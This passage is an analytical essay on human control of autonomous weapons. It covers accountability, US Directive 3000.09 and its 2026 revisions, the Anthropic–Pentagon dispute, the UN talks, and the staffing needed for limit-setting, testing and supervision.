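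However, people can do this weighing in advance. A captain who switches on a warship's automatic defences far from any civilian vessel has in effect made that judgement for every incoming missile. Judgements made in advance are less reliable when circumstances change. Destroying a bridge may justify some risk to civilians while enemy tanks are approaching it, but not after the tank crews have surrendered. The law therefore gives a good reason to limit where and for how long a weapon may act alone, and a weaker reason to have a person approve every shot.

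Another reason to leave decisions to people is that someone must be responsible for them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon did something its makers and users couldn't have foreseen or prevented, nobody could fairly be blamed for it. The usual reply is that the commander who chose to use the weapon is responsible, since armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they can't watch every minute.

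That reply works best when the weapon does roughly what the commander approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and break the law in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Adding a human approver doesn't necessarily help, because an officer with 20 seconds for each target could take the blame without a real chance to catch the mistake.

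Some people think killing by machine disrespects the dead, an objection Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised in a 2013 report. A person can recognise another human being and decide to show mercy, whereas a machine only matches patterns. But artillery crews have long killed people they never see, and most civilians would presumably care more about their chance of being killed than about whether the killer understood what he was doing. The objection is strongest against weapons that target people and has little force against those that shoot down missiles. Even where it applies, people still have to decide how many extra deaths to accept for the sake of respect.

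Political leaders also need to control how far a war escalates. If both sides' weapons reacted to each other within seconds, a skirmish could grow before any leader chose to expand it. But soldiers sometimes exceed their orders, and a machine might keep to its limits more strictly. Hill and Gerras point out that authoritarian governments may want autonomous weapons because soldiers can turn against their rulers. Machines could therefore increase political control but remove a safeguard, because a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd.

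Hill and Gerras object that future battles will be too fast for human approval. They quote Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They may be right about defending a ship against a swarm of missiles, but the objection is much less convincing for attacking a building or starting a war, where leaders often have hours or days to decide.

### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

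Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake that both sides of this debate can cite. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

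A supporter of automation can point out that experienced soldiers with good equipment all made the same mistake. Exhaustion may have contributed, and the first report may have influenced the second. Software that knew the position of every Ranger might have blocked the order. Ramos concedes that AI could have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions.

Ramos nevertheless wants a person to make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that in close combat on the ground AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". A figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. The shooting doesn't support this claim about AI's abilities, because the people there misread the situation. It better supports the argument about responsibility,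 since Ramos knew what he had decided and could answer for it at once.

Both sides could accept software that can stop a shot but not order one. Such software would have helped Ramos if it had detected the Rangers' positions correctly. If it had got their positions wrong during a real attack, it could have stopped the platoon from defending itself, so someone would also have to decide who may override it.

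### What US rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and analysts often cite a "human in the loop" rule that doesn't exist.

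The word "appropriate" has no fixed definition. Just Security reports that US diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive is more specific in other ways:

- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them.
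- Testing must include an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions.

The main exemptions from the senior approvals are for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The supervised systems may choose missiles and other objects as targets, but not people.

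The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which may leave out software like Maven that helps choose targets for ordinary missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a drone that picks its own target could need approval from three senior officials, while a program that recommends a thousand targets to hurried reviewers might not.

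Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement, though American diplomats were still citing that requirement in March. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

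Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might then close its bases to US forces. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

A Senate committee has proposed writing a more detailed requirement for human judgement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's June draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would make it possible to compare the mistakes of people and machines. The draft would also ban AI from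 deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who may set such limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful use", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. The Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to the military's existing rules on human control.

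The two positions differed in substance, because US rules let senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons. Just Security says it knows of no report that the United States has used such weapons for attack, but that the Pentagon hasn't directly denied doing so.

The June memorandum favored the government. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against government policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. It also requires them to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the contract rule as a response to Anthropic.

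The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. An army also can't base its plans on software that its supplier may switch off during a battle. But a company may know more than its customer about where its model fails. Better test results should change the company's mind if it refuses because the model is too unreliable, but they wouldn't if it objects to any killing by machine.

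### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under a treaty on conventional weapons. At the March 2026 session of the treaty's expert group in Geneva, more than 70 states supported a binding requirement for human control at every stage from design to use, in wording such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Lieber Institute reports that the United States rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". American diplomats argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that one fixed standard can't suit both a system for shooting down drones and a weapon that searches for targets in a city.

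The group was supposed to prepare recommendations for a conference in November 2026. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so even a large majority can't impose a rule on states that object. The UN had also aimed for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, a goal that Just Security described in July as unmet.

A ban would also be hard to verify. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that inspectors can count and destroy chemical weapons, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. Just Security reports that the Altius drone, made by the US firm Anduril, can carry out a whole attack alone, but that in 2023 an operator still made the final decision. An inspector who examined the drone might not be able to tell whether its owner would keep an operator in charge of that decision during a war. Trabucco adds that attempts to ban weapons central to military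 power usually collapse.

### Setting limits and checking data

People still have to decide what a weapon is for, even if it selects its own targets. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post lists what commanders set in advance: the mission, its boundaries, the rules of engagement, the conditions for calling off an attack, and the confidence level the machine must reach before it acts.

That last setting depends on the judgement of payoffs that economists describe. Let A be the value of destroying a real target, H the harm of hitting a wrong one, and p the probability that the target is real. Firing is better on average than holding fire when pA is greater than (1 − p)H, or

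p > H/(A + H).

If hitting a wrong target does nine times as much harm as hitting a correct one does good, the weapon should fire only when the chance that the target is correct is above 90%. But the commander also has to know whether the machine's stated confidence is accurate, and it wasn't accurate for the US Air Force's experimental missile detector.

AI can already draft such limits and suggest cases in which they would go wrong. Armed forces may need fewer officers to write them, because one set can govern hundreds of weapons. Those officers will probably be fairly senior, since every weapon would repeat their mistakes. They will need training in writing precisely, because "that formation of tanks" and "any armoured vehicle" may sound similar to a commander in a hurry but give a weapon very different permissions.

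People also have to choose and check the data. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave all its branches 30 days to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data. Under the June memorandum, the military and intelligence agencies must start exchanging data and AI models. Sharing lets a correction benefit more systems, but it can also spread a wrong label to them.

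AI is taking over much of the searching and comparing, and Maven has flagged inconsistent intelligence since the changes made after Minab. Analysts who know where the data came from, many of them fairly junior, still have to find out which of two conflicting records is right, perhaps by requesting a new photograph. They need the skill to spot an error and the authority to correct it in an official database.

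### Testing and supervising

Testing takes more work when machines make more of the decisions. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 engagements without that mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). AI can run thousands of simulated engagements and write new test cases, but people have to check that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

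Frequent updates add to the work. Directive 3000.09 requires new senior approvals when a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Drone makers in Ukraine may need such changes within weeks, so a force could fall behind if it followed the rule strictly, but skipping the rule would mean using software nobody had properly tested. More testers would ease the problem. The directive calls for courses and certification for them, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its main operational testing office by two-thirds.

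AI could reduce the number of operators needed for supervision more than for any other task. If each drone needs t minutes of attention every T minutes, one person can supervise at most T/t drones. An operator whose drones each need two minutes of attention every 20 minutes can supervise up to ten. If better AI halves how often the drones need help, the operator can supervise up to 20.

These numbers apply only if the drones need help at different times. If an enemy jammer affects all ten at once, the last one waits 18 minutes for help, and the last of 20 would wait 38. A force that staffs for an average day will have too few people on the worst day, so it needs spare operators or drones that can safely wait.

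Armed forces have begun to create jobs for this work. In 2024, the US Navy introduced a robotics specialism for enlisted sailors, and Ukraine made its drone forces a separate military branch. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone work, and each service will set up its own part of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

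*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to start work by October 2027. Its planners set 4 December 2026 as the date for telling the services what robotics career fields and "ratings" to create. Ratings are the Navy's enlisted occupations, which suggests much of the work will go to enlisted specialists, whereas the pilots of crewed US combat aircraft are officers. It is too early to say whether the new jobs will outnumber those automation removes.

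### Handling surprises and answering for results

A weapon must stop or request operator input when it can't complete its task as intended, so its operator gets the cases it handles worst. AI can suggest why a drone has lost its way or what an unfamiliar vehicle might be. The operator then has to decide whether the suggestion is right, despite being out of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

Giving routine work to AI also affects how armed forces produce experts. A senior analyst who notices that something is wrong with a picture has usually spent years looking at ordinary ones. If AI takes over the ordinary pictures, an armed force may need to give junior analysts more practice than its daily work requires, which would offset some of the savings in staff.

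Forces are also adding specialists and training. In December 2025 the US Army announced a career path for officers who specialise in AI. The June memorandum required a curriculum on how to use AI and where it fails, and a reserve of outside experts the government can call on. Courses can teach AI's known weaknesses, but handling surprises also requires experience of the work itself, so an AI specialist who doesn't know infantry combat would be a poor substitute for a sergeant.

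A person also has to answer for the results, because AI can't be demoted or put on trial. AI can record what the software detected, what it recommended and who approved the attack, and assemble those records for investigators. The memorandum keeps commanders responsible and accountable for the use of AI, but a commander can fairly answer only for decisions they had the information and authority to change.

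This probably means that fewer people would approve each attack, but they would have more time and power to refuse. Lawyers would do some of the work. Trabucco counts them as part of human control because they assess whether a weapon can comply with the law. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units to use because formal doctrine hasn't yet provided them.

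Ramos could explain his order straight away because he had given it himself and knew which reports he had relied on. To do the same, an officer in charge of 20 drones would need good records and the training to understand them.
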